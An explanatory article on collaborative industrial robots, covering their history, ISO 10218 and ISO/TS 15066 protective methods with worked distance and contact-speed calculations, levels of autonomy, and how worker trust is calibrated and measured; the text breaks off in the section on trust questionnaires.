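# Collaborative robots: how they are made safe to work beside, how people come to trust them, and when to give them more autonomy

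## What a collaborative robot is, and what trust and autonomy mean

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot intended to work close to people without a fence between them. Most cobots are jointed arms on a bench or pedestal that feed machines, hand over parts or pack boxes while someone works within reach. They are a type of industrial robot, which the American National Standards Institute's explainer *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that can move along three or more axes. That description doesn't mention people, who worked away from industrial robots for most of their history.

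### From the fence to the shared bench

George Devol filed the patent for the first industrial robot, the Unimate, in 1954, and General Motors later installed one in a die-casting plant. It stored its commands step by step and, according to ANSI, was designed to handle parts of up to 500 pounds. Such an arm runs its program whether or not a person is in the way. A fence keeps people out, usually with a gate that stops the arm when opened. This works well when the job divides cleanly between robot and person, but badly when a person has to reach in every minute, or when a small workshop changes products every week and has no floor space for a cage.

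A collaborative robot, or cobot, works beside people without a fence, so it needs other safety measures. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of the safety limits for contact between people and robots, say these usually include lightweight structures, rounded edges, and sensors connected to a controller designed for safety. They think cobots appeal to businesses mainly because they suit small batches and are quick to set up, which makes automation possible for firms that could never afford a dedicated robot line. They also cite operational studies in which people and robots working together cut the time for a work cycle by up to 50% compared with people alone. That is the maximum, and the reduction in an ordinary installation is likely to be smaller.

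The first cobots were safe simply because they could not move by themselves. In 1994 General Motors began looking for robot-like equipment safe enough to work with its employees. J. Edward Colgate, Witaya Wannasuphoprasit and Michael Peshkin, at Northwestern University, presented their answer in 1996, devices that a person moved and a computer steered. The simplest was a single wheel under a handle. The person pushed, and the computer turned the wheel to set the direction in which it could roll. By keeping the wheel parallel to a chosen line, the computer could make a load slide along that line, as if against a wall, and arrive in the right place. Brent Gillespie, a postdoctoral researcher in the group, coined the word "cobot" and won fifty dollars for it in a naming contest.

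Today's cobots share little with those devices except the name. Three researchers founded Universal Robots in Odense, Denmark, in 2005, after concluding that the robots on the market were too heavy, expensive and unwieldy for small companies. In 2008 they released the UR5, the first commercially viable cobot arm. It had six joints, weighed 18.4 kg, lifted 5 kg and reached 85 cm. It also moved under its own power, so the guarantee of 1996 no longer held. A motor-driven arm can hit someone, so its safety has to come from limits on its speed, its force or its distance from people, and those limits depend on sensors and software that can fail. The arms have also grown since then, and the company's UR30, from 2024, weighs 64 kg and lifts 30 kg.

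Cobots are still a minority of industrial robots. In September 2026, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from the industry's global association, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), reported that factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation and had installed more than 600,000 of them during 2025, but it gave no separate figure for cobots. Plastech's *Automotive leads new installs IFR data for Europe and world*, a trade report on IFR statistics, puts 2024 sales at more than 64,500 cobots, nearly 12% of all new robot installations and 13% more than in 2023. In 2017, the figure was just over 11,000, or 2.8% of installations. If cobots kept their 2024 share in 2025, factories installed roughly 70,000 more that year.

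These sales figures count robots by what their makers designed them for. IFR's infographic *Collaborative Robots* defines cobots as robots designed to perform tasks in collaboration with workers. By that definition, a cobot inside a locked cage still counts, but a conventional arm that stops whenever a scanner detects someone nearby does not. So the figures are only a rough guide to how many people work beside an unfenced robot. They are a better guide to the market, where material handling and assembly brought in the most revenue in 2025, according to Industrial Technology's *Cobot shipments will more than double by 2030*.

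### Why the standard calls the application collaborative

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers what an integrator, the firm that installs the robot, builds around it. A new edition of both parts came out in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work. As The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains, it incorporated the requirements for collaborative work that had been in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066. It also changed what "collaborative" applies to. Zanella and colleagues note that, under the new Part 2, an integrator can design, verify and validate an application as collaborative, but not a robot.

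Whether a robot arm is safe depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Most people would call a light, slow arm with padded joints safe if it stops as soon as its sensors register resistance. With a knife in its gripper, the same arm moves no faster and pushes no harder. But an edge with a hundredth of the contact area puts a hundred times the pressure on the skin, and the blade may be well into a hand before the resistance is large enough to trigger a stop. If a sponge replaces the knife, the arm is harmless again. The same arm can also become dangerous if it carries a sheet-metal part with a sharp burr, moves at face height, or works where it could pin someone against a wall.

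A collaborative application is therefore the whole installation (robot, tool, workpiece, task and space) judged safe for shared work. ISO (2025) describes the robot of Part 1 as partly completed machinery, which fits an arm that has no workpiece or task yet. The robot's own properties still matter. Part 1 sets requirements for robots meant for collaborative use, and ANSI lists among its additions a test of the maximum force that certain robots can exert. The integrator uses the test results in the risk assessment, which is still required.

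The change was also aimed at the belief that a cobot's design makes it inherently safe. Zanella and colleagues see a concrete risk in this belief, because people who hold it install too few protective measures. Industry material encourages it. IFR's *How robots work alongside humans* presents cobots as robots that "most often require no additional safety measures" on the factory floor. That may well be true of many light tasks, but only a risk assessment of the particular task can establish it, and a buyer who assumes it is true of the robot itself will skip the assessment. Even a perfect robot could not guarantee safety, because safety also depends on what people do. Zanella and colleagues ask what a robot could do to remain "safe" if a person ran into it while it was standing still.

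The ISO standard covers only industrial settings, so it excludes consumer products, healthcare and any place open to the public. It also leaves out hazards from movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform, which is an important gap for walking robots.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Even when an integrator has done all this properly, the person at the bench still has to decide, many times an hour, whether to watch the arm or get on with the work. Psychologists describe that decision in terms of trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and much of the research starts from this definition. An assembler who knew exactly what the arm would do next, or had nothing to lose if it went wrong, would not need to trust it.

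A person working beside a cobot is vulnerable in two ways. The arm could hurt them, and it could bring the wrong part or bring it late. A worker can be confident that the arm will never hurt anyone and still expect it to drop screws regularly.

Reliance is whether a person leaves the robot to act, checks it, or takes over. Lee and See distinguish it from trust because trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An assembler who is behind on the day's quota may let a robot run without trusting it, while another who trusts the robot completely may still check every part because the quality department requires it. Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, and records of glances and takeovers measure reliance, so an experimenter who measures only one can easily draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

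Trust is calibrated when it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Overtrust exceeds the robot's abilities and leads people to use it where it will fail. Undertrust falls short of those abilities and leads people to waste them. Workers may watch over a competent arm on top of doing their own work, or switch it off, in which case the firm has paid for a robot it doesn't use.

Lee and See add two ideas that make calibration more exact. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Suppose an arm hands over steel brackets correctly 99 times in 100 but glass covers only 80 times in 100. An assembler who expects about 90% success with both is nearly right on average, but will check the brackets too often and the covers too seldom. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the whole machine. An assembler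 with specific trust might rely on the gripper but doubt the camera, or rely on the arm in the morning but watch it in the late afternoon, when low sun shines into the lens.

They also distinguish three things on which trust can rest. Performance is what the automation has done so far. Process is an understanding of how it works, such as knowing that the arm finds parts by their outline and will confuse two parts with the same outline. Purpose is what its designers built it to do. Newcomers haven't seen the machine perform and often have little idea how it works. That leaves its purpose, which they can infer from the name if the machine is sold as "collaborative".

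### Levels of autonomy

How much trust a robot needs depends on how much it does without a person. The best-known scale for this has ten levels and comes from a 1978 report by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank on remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At level one, the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and tells the person in time for them to stop it. At level ten, it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

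The scale mostly measures who decides, and a single number can't show that a machine has a high level of automation in one part of a task and a low level in another. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens split the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. They advised designers to consider first how a given level affects the human operator's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious its mistakes would be, rather than assume that a higher level is better.

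Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the idea to robots in *Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2014). They define autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its surroundings, plan and act towards a goal without outside control. They name ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy, according to who does the sensing, planning and acting. For shared work, it helps to add checking whether the action succeeded, because a person often keeps doing this long after handing the rest to the robot. A robot's level of autonomy is then how much of the sensing, planning, acting and checking it does without a person.

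The IFR has a separate scale for how closely a person and a robot work together. At the lowest level, coexistence, they work side by side but share no workspace. At the second level they take turns on the same part, and at the third they work on it at the same time. At the highest level, the robot responds to the worker's movements as they happen. Most industrial cobots share a workspace with people but do their own tasks or take turns. A robot can work closely with a person and have almost no autonomy, as the devices of 1996 did.

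### One task at four levels

An assembler might build gearboxes at a bench and need a steel bracket for each one. The brackets lie in a tray just out of comfortable reach, and a cobot arm stands between the tray and the bench.

When the arm is *hand-guided*, the assembler holds a handle near the gripper, leads the arm to the tray, presses a button to close the gripper and leads the arm back. The motors carry the weight. The assembler does the sensing, planning and checking, and shares the acting with the arm. The assembler relies on the arm to do little more than hold the bracket and not lurch.

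When the arm is *scripted*, it repeats a fixed routine: go to this point, close, go to that point, wait, open. On many cobots, the assembler can write the script by leading the arm through the motion once while the controller records it. IFR lists this method among the reasons cobots are easy to program. Beer, Fisk and Rogers call the scripted level batch processing. It is still close to the bottom of Sheridan and Verplank's scale because a person made every decision in advance, even though the arm now moves with nobody touching it. The change is large for the assembler, because the arm now comes towards them at moments they did not choose. It will also close its gripper on nothing if someone has moved the tray.

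When the arm *proposes actions for approval*, it uses a camera and a program that chooses movements based on the camera's images. Roboticists call this program a policy, and it is often learned from examples rather than written by hand. The policy picks a bracket out of a jumbled tray, marks it on a screen and suggests a place to hand it over. The arm moves once the assembler presses a button. This is level five on the 1978 scale and close to what Beer and her colleagues call decision support. The assembler now relies on the robot's sensing and on part of its planning. The button is a safeguard only if the assembler looks at the screen before pressing it. By the three-hundredth bracket of the day, the assembler may no longer be looking, and pressing the button without looking moves the robot to the next level of autonomy without anyone having decided on the change.

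When the arm *acts alone with a person on call*, it tracks progress on the gearbox, fetches the next bracket, holds it out, and lets go when it detects the assembler's grip. If it can't find a bracket, or the bracket slips, it tries again or calls its supervisor, who may correct it, stop it or take over. Each of these actions is an intervention. The supervisor may be the assembler or someone across the hall who oversees six arms. Because the robot now does much of the checking itself, it can also make a mistake without noticing and so fail to call for help.

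The arm, the bracket and the bench stay the same throughout, as do the sharp edges on a badly cut bracket. But more and more things can go wrong before a person has a chance to catch them.

### Willing to rely, and right to rely

At each of these levels, we can ask whether people are willing to rely on the robot and whether the evidence justifies relying on it. These questions are easy to confuse because, in ordinary speech, "people trust it" can be taken as a recommendation.

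Suppose the arm, acting alone, has handed over 2,000 steel brackets without dropping one. The day-shift assembler has seen most of them. She holds out her hand without looking up, and she is right to. Then the firm introduces a thin, shiny aluminium bracket for a new model, and she holds out her hand for it in the same way. She is as willing to rely on the arm as before, but she has no evidence that it can handle aluminium brackets, because there are none in its record, and cameras are known to have trouble with reflections off shiny metal.

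The night-shift assembler joined last week. On his first evening he leaned across the bench and the arm halted with a jolt. This was a protective stop, a safety function working as designed, but he took it for a malfunction. Since then he has been unwilling to use the arm and has fetched his steel brackets from the tray himself, even though the arm has a good record with steel.

The 2,000 brackets also do not show that the arm cannot injure anyone. Serious accidents are rare enough that a dangerous installation can run for months without one. The evidence on injury has to come mainly from validating the application, by measuring forces and stopping distances and testing the reliability of the stop that startled the night-shift assembler.

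A manager could change the answer to one question without changing the answer to the other. A friendly voice and smoother movement might lead the night-shift assembler to trust the robot without improving its grip on aluminium. If a better camera solved the aluminium problem, he would still walk to the tray.

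## Designing the shared workspace

The integrator who sets up the gearbox bench has to establish that the arm will not injure the assembler before the arm hands over any brackets. The integrator first lists the tasks and the contacts that could happen during them, then assesses the risk of each contact, chooses a way to protect people, calculates limits on speed, force or distance, and measures whether the finished installation stays within them. The limits are hard to calculate without the earlier steps, because the safe speed for a gripper depends on which part of the body it could hit and whether that part could move out of the way.

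Most of the numbers come from the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 uses the same contact limits, so research on the older document still applies.

### Listing the contacts and assessing their risks

The integrator starts with what people will do at the bench, including things they shouldn't do. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), guidance from Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists situations to expect. People may reach into the work area, on purpose or by reflex, lean in to watch, try to clear a malfunction, or grab at a falling part. The arm, the tool or the workpiece can also bump into someone who is doing nothing unusual.

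The tray is probably the most dangerous place at the gearbox bench. The gripper may come down for a bracket just as the assembler reaches in to straighten one, trapping the hand between two metal surfaces. Between the tray and the bench, the arm could swing into the assembler's forearm or chest, which is less serious because the body can move back. If the arm stops unexpectedly, the assembler is likely to bend over the tray to find out why, with their face where the gripper will be when it restarts.

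For each possible contact, the integrator notes which part of the body it would involve, whether that part can move away, how long the contact could last and how sharp the surface is. The risk depends on how badly the contact could hurt someone and how likely it is.

Workspace design can remove many of these risks before anyone buys a sensor. DGUV recommends using flat or padded surfaces, keeping large movements low and away from the head, and turning a workpiece's edges away from the person while it moves. It advises against large, angular or heavy workpieces wherever the design permits contact, because their inertia usually takes the force and pressure over the limits.

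DGUV also sets stricter rules for some parts of the body than for others. The layout should keep the head out of the robot's way, even under foreseeable misuse, and the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. If the integrator can't rule out clamping, it should affect only the hands and arms, and anyone who gets caught needs a way to free themselves, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes. Where design alone can't achieve this, DGUV calls for guards, which may be transparent, so a bench with a fenceless robot may still have a small clear screen at face height.

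### Four ways to protect the person

ISO/TS 15066 describes four protective methods, which differ mainly in when the robot has to slow down. An integrator can use different methods at different points in the same task.

With a *monitored stop*, the robot works at full speed while it is alone and stands still while a person is in its space. The motors stay powered so that work can resume at once, and a safety function checks that the arm doesn't move. The lost working time is negligible if someone loads a machine once an hour, but the gearbox assembler never leaves, so the arm would never move. Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025) note in *New standards for industrial robots*, an analysis from Italy's workplace accident insurer, that the 2025 standard no longer counts this method as a collaborative capability. It remains available as a safety function, now called "monitored standstill".

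With *hand guiding*, the arm moves only as the person leads it. The person normally also holds a three-position switch that permits movement only in its middle position. The arm therefore stops if the person lets go or clenches the switch in alarm. Because the robot moves at the person's pace and occupies their hands, hand guiding is reasonable for positioning a heavy gearbox housing but poorly suited to fetching a bracket.

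*Speed and separation monitoring* keeps the robot far enough from a person that it can stop before contact. The arm can run fast in an empty space, then slow down and stop as someone approaches. This takes up floor space and interrupts work, sometimes unnecessarily. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, point out that the usual sensors can hardly distinguish a person from a driverless cart, so a cart delivering parts stops the robot just as a person would. To fix this, they tried thermal cameras, which could detect a person up to 4 m away.

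*Power and force limiting* allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits for each part of the body. The robot can keep working with someone right beside it, but it has to move slowly. Without sensors to detect people, it has to move slowly even when nobody is there. Zanella and colleagues reported speed limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm, without a tool or load. The robot could travel at about 1.7 m/s on average if it could hit only an upper arm that was free to move. The limit fell to 0.10 m/s if the integrator had to assume that any contact might be with a face and that the person might have no room to recoil.

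The difference is large enough to make combining methods worthwhile. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe work by Lucci and others in which a robot monitored its distance from the operator and, when the operator came close, continued at a speed safe for contact instead of stopping. It stopped only if they touched, and production efficiency rose. The gearbox bench could sensibly use distance monitoring on the far side of the tray, where only a passer-by could get in the way, and force limiting everywhere the assembler can reach.

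### Calculating a safe distance

The *protective separation distance* is the smallest gap at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 builds it up from six parts:

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Sh is how far the person can move towards the robot from the moment of detection until the robot has stopped. Sr is how far the robot travels while its sensors and controller react, and Ss is how far it then travels while braking. C, the intrusion distance, is how far a hand or arm can get into the monitored space before the sensor detects it. Zd is the uncertainty in the person's measured position, and Zr is the uncertainty in the robot's.

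Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the usual assumption for a fast walk, while the arm moves towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react and the arm takes 0.3 s to stop. If the arm brakes steadily, its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. C is 0.10 m and the two uncertainties total 0.06 m. The right-hand column repeats the calculation for an arm that moves at half the speed and stops in half the time.

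| Part of the distance | Robot at 1.0 m/s | Robot at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Sh: person approaches | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.15) = 0.40 m |
| Sr: robot moves while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m |
| Ss: robot moves while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.15 m | 0.5 × 0.15 ÷ 2 = 0.04 m |
| C: intrusion before detection | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Zd + Zr: position uncertainties | 0.06 m | 0.06 m |
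| **S: separation distance** | **1.05 m** | **0.65 m** |

Most of the distance comes from the person, who covers 64 cm while the faster robot covers 25 cm. Slowing the robot saves 40 cm, 24 cm of it because the robot stops sooner and the person has less time to walk. Even so, an assembler at the bench is nearly always within 65 cm of an arm that hands them things. Distance monitoring alone would keep the robot stopped for most of the shift, so it suits places that people only visit.

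The integrator can either keep one fixed distance based on worst-case values or continually recalculate the distance from measured speeds. The second option lets the robot run faster when someone nearby is standing still, but it depends heavily on the sensors. Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) tested it in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* on a FANUC industrial arm that can lift 25 kg, using a prototype laser scanner that mapped the space in three dimensions. The scanner took 0.2 s between scans, the computer took another 0.2 s to process each one, and the researchers allowed 0.512 s for the arm to stop. With those delays, which add far more to the required distance than the arm's speed does, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would need about 1.8 m of clearance from an arm moving at 0.2 m/s.

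The researchers then filmed 12 encounters with the arm moving at 0.2 m/s and checked whether it stopped with at least 20 cm to spare. It always stopped before hitting anyone, but in three encounters the gap was too small. All five encounters with a person walking slowly towards the robot passed. In two of the failures, only the person's hands approached the robot, and the system detected them too late in one case and not at all in the other. Adjusting the numbers in the formula cannot protect a hand that the sensor misses, and an assembler's hands are near the robot more often than any other part of the body. The integrator therefore has to test detection separately, which is harder when the detector is a learned program.

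### Calculating a safe contact speed

If the design permits contact, the integrator needs to know how fast the robot may be moving when it hits someone. Zanella and colleagues calculate this speed by modeling the collision as two blocks with a spring between them. One block is the robot, with mass mR and speed v. The other is the body part it hits, with mass mH, at rest. The spring represents the soft tissue, and its stiffness k is the force needed to compress it by a given distance.

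On contact, the spring starts to compress, which slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The force is greatest when the spring is shortest, and at that moment both blocks are moving at the same speed, u. Momentum stays the same throughout, so:

u = mR·v / (mR + mH)

The two blocks moving together have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the contact. The missing energy has gone into the spring:

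½·mR·v² − ½·(mR + mH)·u² = ½·[mR·mH / (mR + mH)]·v²

A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting this equal to the missing energy and solving for v gives the highest speed at which the force stays within F:

v = (F/√k) · √(1/mR + 1/mH)

If the person is moving too, v is the speed at which the two approach each other. (The paper's last version of the formula, written in terms of the stored energy U, has a misprint and ends in U instead of √(2U).) ISO/TS 15066 reaches the same formula by assuming the robot and the body don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before any bounce begins.

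*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's values of F, k and mH for twelve regions of the body. They are 140 N, 75 N/mm and 0.6 kg for hands and fingers, and 140 N, 25 N/mm and 40 kg for the chest. These force limits apply to sustained contact and double to 280 N for a brief impact. The limit for the face is 65 N and does not double.

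For the robot's mass, the specification uses half the mass of its moving parts plus its whole load, including the tool. An arm with 18 kg of moving parts and a gripper and bracket totalling 1 kg therefore counts as 10 kg. The formula uses stiffness in newtons per metre, so 75 N/mm becomes 75,000 N/m.

| Contact with a 10 kg robot | Force limit | Tissue stiffness | Mass of body part | Highest speed |
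|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
| Chest, free to move | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.6 m/s |
| Face, free to move | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s |
| Hand, clamped | 140 N | 75 N/mm | treated as infinite | 0.16 m/s |

The robot can move fastest when the body part it might hit is a free hand, because a hand is light and gets knocked aside. At 1.4 m/s, the robot carries about 9 joules of kinetic energy, but only about half a joule goes into compressing the hand. The chest is softer, which helps, but it is too heavy to move away quickly, so its tissue absorbs much more of the energy.

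A clamped hand can't move, so it has to absorb all the robot's energy. The calculation treats the hand's mass as infinite, which makes 1/mH zero. The force can also last, so the lower limit of 140 N applies. Together these changes cut the permitted speed from 1.4 to 0.16 m/s. At 0.16 m/s, an arm would need almost 4 seconds to cross a 60 cm gap that it crosses in 0.6 seconds at 1 m/s.

This is why the tray is a problem. According to DGUV, clamping of hands and forearms determines the design of most installations of this kind. The integrator can limit the loss by slowing the arm only in the last few centimetres above the tray, provided a safety function monitors the arm's position. It may be better still to redesign the tray so there is always room for a hand under the gripper.

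### Where the limits come from

The force and pressure limits appear in the same table but come from different kinds of research. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small metal surface with rounded edges against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure became painful. According to DGUV, which commissioned the study, each limit is the third quartile of the values recorded at that place, meaning that three-quarters of them were at or below it. Most of the people in the study would therefore have begun to feel pain by the time the pressure reached the limit.

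Pain begins well before injury, so Zanella and colleagues consider it a cautious criterion. They also note that there is very little good data on mild injuries, because most injury research has used dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and refer to injuries too slight to reach the lowest grade of the scale accident researchers use. The doubling for brief impacts is based on two older studies, which reported that people tolerate at least twice as much force when it lasts only a moment. DGUV considers all these values conservative enough, but in 2017 it said that further research on the force limits and brief impacts was in preparation.

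An installation has to satisfy both the force limit and the pressure limit. The pressure limit for the back of the non-dominant hand is 190 N/cm². If the edge of a bracket presses on 0.1 cm² of skin, it reaches that pressure at 19 N, well below the force limit of 140 N. But a padded gripper may produce very little pressure anywhere and still push hard enough to damage deeper tissue or knock someone over.

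Zanella and colleagues suggest that an integrator who knows the real contact area can raise the permitted force in proportion, so that twice the area would allow twice the speed. This works only while the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit. On the back of the hand, if the pressure is even, the force limit becomes the stricter one at about three-quarters of a square centimetre, and a larger area allows no further increase.

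Some more recent measurements differ from the older limits. IFA's *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), from the research institute of the German accident insurers, draws on impact studies at 24 places on the body. In its worked example, the limit for a brief impact is 250 N for the back of the hand, fairly close to the 280 N in the specification, but 150 N for the arm, about half the older value. The figures are not strictly comparable, because IFA adjusts its limits to the stiffness of the measuring device, but the difference for the arm is large enough to be a reason for care.

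### Where the contact formula goes wrong

The formula treats human tissue as a spring with a single stiffness. Tissue contains skin, fat, muscle and bone in different proportions, and its resistance changes as it compresses, so a single stiffness can be about right at one force and clearly wrong at another. IFA describes each place on the body with two stiffnesses, one up to a certain depth and one beyond it.

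The rule for the robot's mass is cruder still. It adds half the mass of the moving parts to the load, which gives the same figure however the arm moves. But the arm's effective mass, or how heavy it feels in a collision, depends on its posture and direction of motion, much as a door is harder to push near the hinge than near the handle. Zanella and colleagues compared the rule with a more exact calculation for the Panda across its workspace. For contact with a body part that was free to move, the rule cut the average permitted speed to between 56% and 90% of what the more exact calculation allowed, depending on the part of the body. This slows the robot but is otherwise harmless. In some postures, however, the effective mass can be greater than the rule gives, and the calculated speed is then too high.

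The specification has a more dangerous weakness in how it handles clamping. It lowers the force limit for a clamped hand to 140 N but does not change the hand's mass in the formula. An integrator who follows it literally uses 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still move away, and gets a speed limit of 0.68 m/s for the 10 kg robot. With an infinite mass, the limit is 0.16 m/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend using the infinite mass whenever clamping is possible, and the more than fourfold difference is a strong argument for doing so. They found the largest discrepancies for the neck, hands and arms.

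Even careful readers of the specification can disagree about which calculation applies. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, found that the specification defines its two types of contact in two different ways. One definition of "quasi-static" contact requires only that the body part can't move, while the other also requires the force to last for an extended time. Many cobots now back away as soon as they detect a collision. If such a robot hits a trapped hand and retreats within half a second, the contact is quasi-static by the first definition but not by the second.

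This greatly affects the speed limit. For the UR10e, a cobot with about twice the payload of the UR5, an integrator who assumes brief contact with a hand that is free to move calculates a limit of 1.25 m/s. One who assumes the hand cannot move gets 0.28 m/s with the same force limit of 280 N. Kirschner and colleagues propose separate terms for whether the body can move and how long the force lasts, which would remove the ambiguity with almost no effort.

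### Measuring the contact

The calculation is so approximate that it serves mainly to choose a starting speed. The integrator then lets the robot run into a measuring instrument. DGUV describes a device, fixed where the contact could occur, with a spring and a soft pad that imitate a part of the body. Sensors record force and pressure at least a thousand times a second. For clamping, the integrator compares the lasting force with the sustained limit and any initial peak with the higher limit for brief contact. For a bump in free space, the integrator compares only the peak with the brief-contact limit.

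If either force or pressure is too high, the installation fails. The integrator first reduces the robot's speed and force settings. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator usually changes the hardware, for example by adding padding, a larger contact surface or an elastic gripper.

Only limits that are safety functions count in these tests. A slow speed set in the ordinary program gives no protection if a fault or a later edit can change it, so the integrator has to disable such limits for the measurement or assume the worst case. IFA warns that many installations in earlier studies exceeded the permitted limits unnecessarily. The robots had the right safety functions, but someone had set the parameters incorrectly.

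Measurements also show that the formula can be far off in either direction. Kirschner and colleagues drove several cobots into a device that imitated an immovable hand. A Techman TM5 arm, moving at the speed that should have produced 280 N, produced 427 N near the centre of its workspace and 292 N farther out. They did not test the speeds calculated for a free hand, because they expected forces above the 500 N that the device could withstand.

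Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions with two cobots and a conventional industrial arm, with and without a soft covering. In some set-ups, a robot could move at up to four times the speed calculated from the simple formula and still keep its impact force within the limit. The padding alone reduced the force by about 40% in collisions where the struck object could move. The force also depended on the direction of impact and the type of stop that the collision triggered, which the formula leaves out. They conclude that each installation needs its own measurements, which seems right because an integrator can't tell beforehand whether the formula will be too cautious or not cautious enough.

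The drawback is the time it takes. Kirschner and colleagues needed about 50 minutes to find a suitable speed for one position and one part of the body. For three contact points and two body parts, they estimate more than five hours, excluding pressure measurements and changes to the robot's path. Repeating this whenever the installation changes would take most of a working day, which reduces the cobot's advantage of being quick to set up. The researchers suggest mapping each robot model's measured forces at different speeds and positions, so that integrators could start near a suitable speed and avoid many of the repeated trials. However, a map of the bare arm wouldn't account for the edges of a particular bracket.

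### What the 2025 standard kept and added

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept most of this method. Part 2, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), has a section on assessing the risk of contact and retains hand guiding, distance monitoring and force limiting as ways for people and robots to work together. The separation distance is in a *normative* annex, binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard. The contact limits are in an *informative* annex, which offers guidance, as is the advice on validating installations that use them. Since the limits are unchanged, the criticisms of how they deal with clamping are still relevant.

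Much of the rest is new or more explicit. By ANSI's count, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. Part 2 now includes guidance on grippers and other tools, and on stations where people load and unload parts by hand. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that it also sets out many more safety functions than before, including monitoring of speed limits and safeguards against an unexpected restart, which could injure an assembler bending over the tray. Stating these functions outright leaves integrators less to work out for themselves. A common complaint about the earlier edition was that it left them too much. Ferraro and colleagues say integrators often had to carry out a demanding risk assessment without being told which measures to adopt.

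Part 1 now divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has moving parts that weigh no more than 10 kg, and it can move no faster than 250 mm/s and exert no more than 50 N. These must be the physical limits of the arm, so turning down a stronger robot's settings does not make it Class I. All other robots are Class II. The force limit is well chosen, since 50 N is below the lowest limit for any part of the body, which is 65 N for the face. Spread over half a square centimetre, 50 N produces a pressure of 100 N/cm², which is also below the lowest pressure limit.

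Because a Class I robot can do little harm by itself, its safety functions need only performance level b, on a reliability scale from a to e. Class II robots generally need level d. Ferraro and colleagues warn that if a weak, slow arm carries a dangerous tool, the application may need a more reliable stop than the arm provides, and the integrator then has to add one. They also found that the text is inconsistent about the minimum contact area for the force test, giving 0.5 cm² in one part and 1 cm² in another.

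The standard also adds cybersecurity. The safety of a collaborative application depends on settings for speed, force and position, and an intruder who changed them over a network could invalidate the integrator's measurements. The standard covers cybersecurity only where it affects the robot's safety, so a firm that wants to protect its production data needs other guidance.

The industry group A3 (2025) published the US version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, in September 2025. Its first two parts adopt the two parts of ISO 10218. A third part, published in October, is for the firms that use the robots and covers safe operation and risk assessment after the integrator has left. At the gearbox bench, this would include assessing the switch from steel brackets to thin aluminium ones. Even if the arm and its speed stayed the same, the thinner edge would put more pressure on a hand, so the firm would have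 to measure the contact again.

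## Measuring trust as people work with the robot

Once the integrator has measured the contact forces, the gearbox assembler can start work, and the firm can begin to find out whether she trusts the arm and whether she should. It can judge her trust from what she says about the arm and what she does around it, but it can learn whether that trust is warranted only by recording how often the arm hands over each kind of bracket correctly. Researchers have put far more effort into measuring people than robots. In most of their experiments they set the robot's reliability themselves, whereas a firm has to measure it.

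### Asking people

Most researchers measure trust with a questionnaire. Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) is one of the best known. Its short version has 14 items, each asking what percentage of the time a robot will do something, such as function successfully, follow directions or malfunction. Reversing the negative items and averaging the answers gives a score from 0 to 100%. For *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair* (2025), Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues chose the scale because it suits repeated measurement, and gave it to people several times during each task.

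The items on feedback and communication count as much towards the score as the items on errors, so a robot that talks can score higher than a silent one that makes the same number of mistakes. A score of 80% therefore does not mean that someone expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time.

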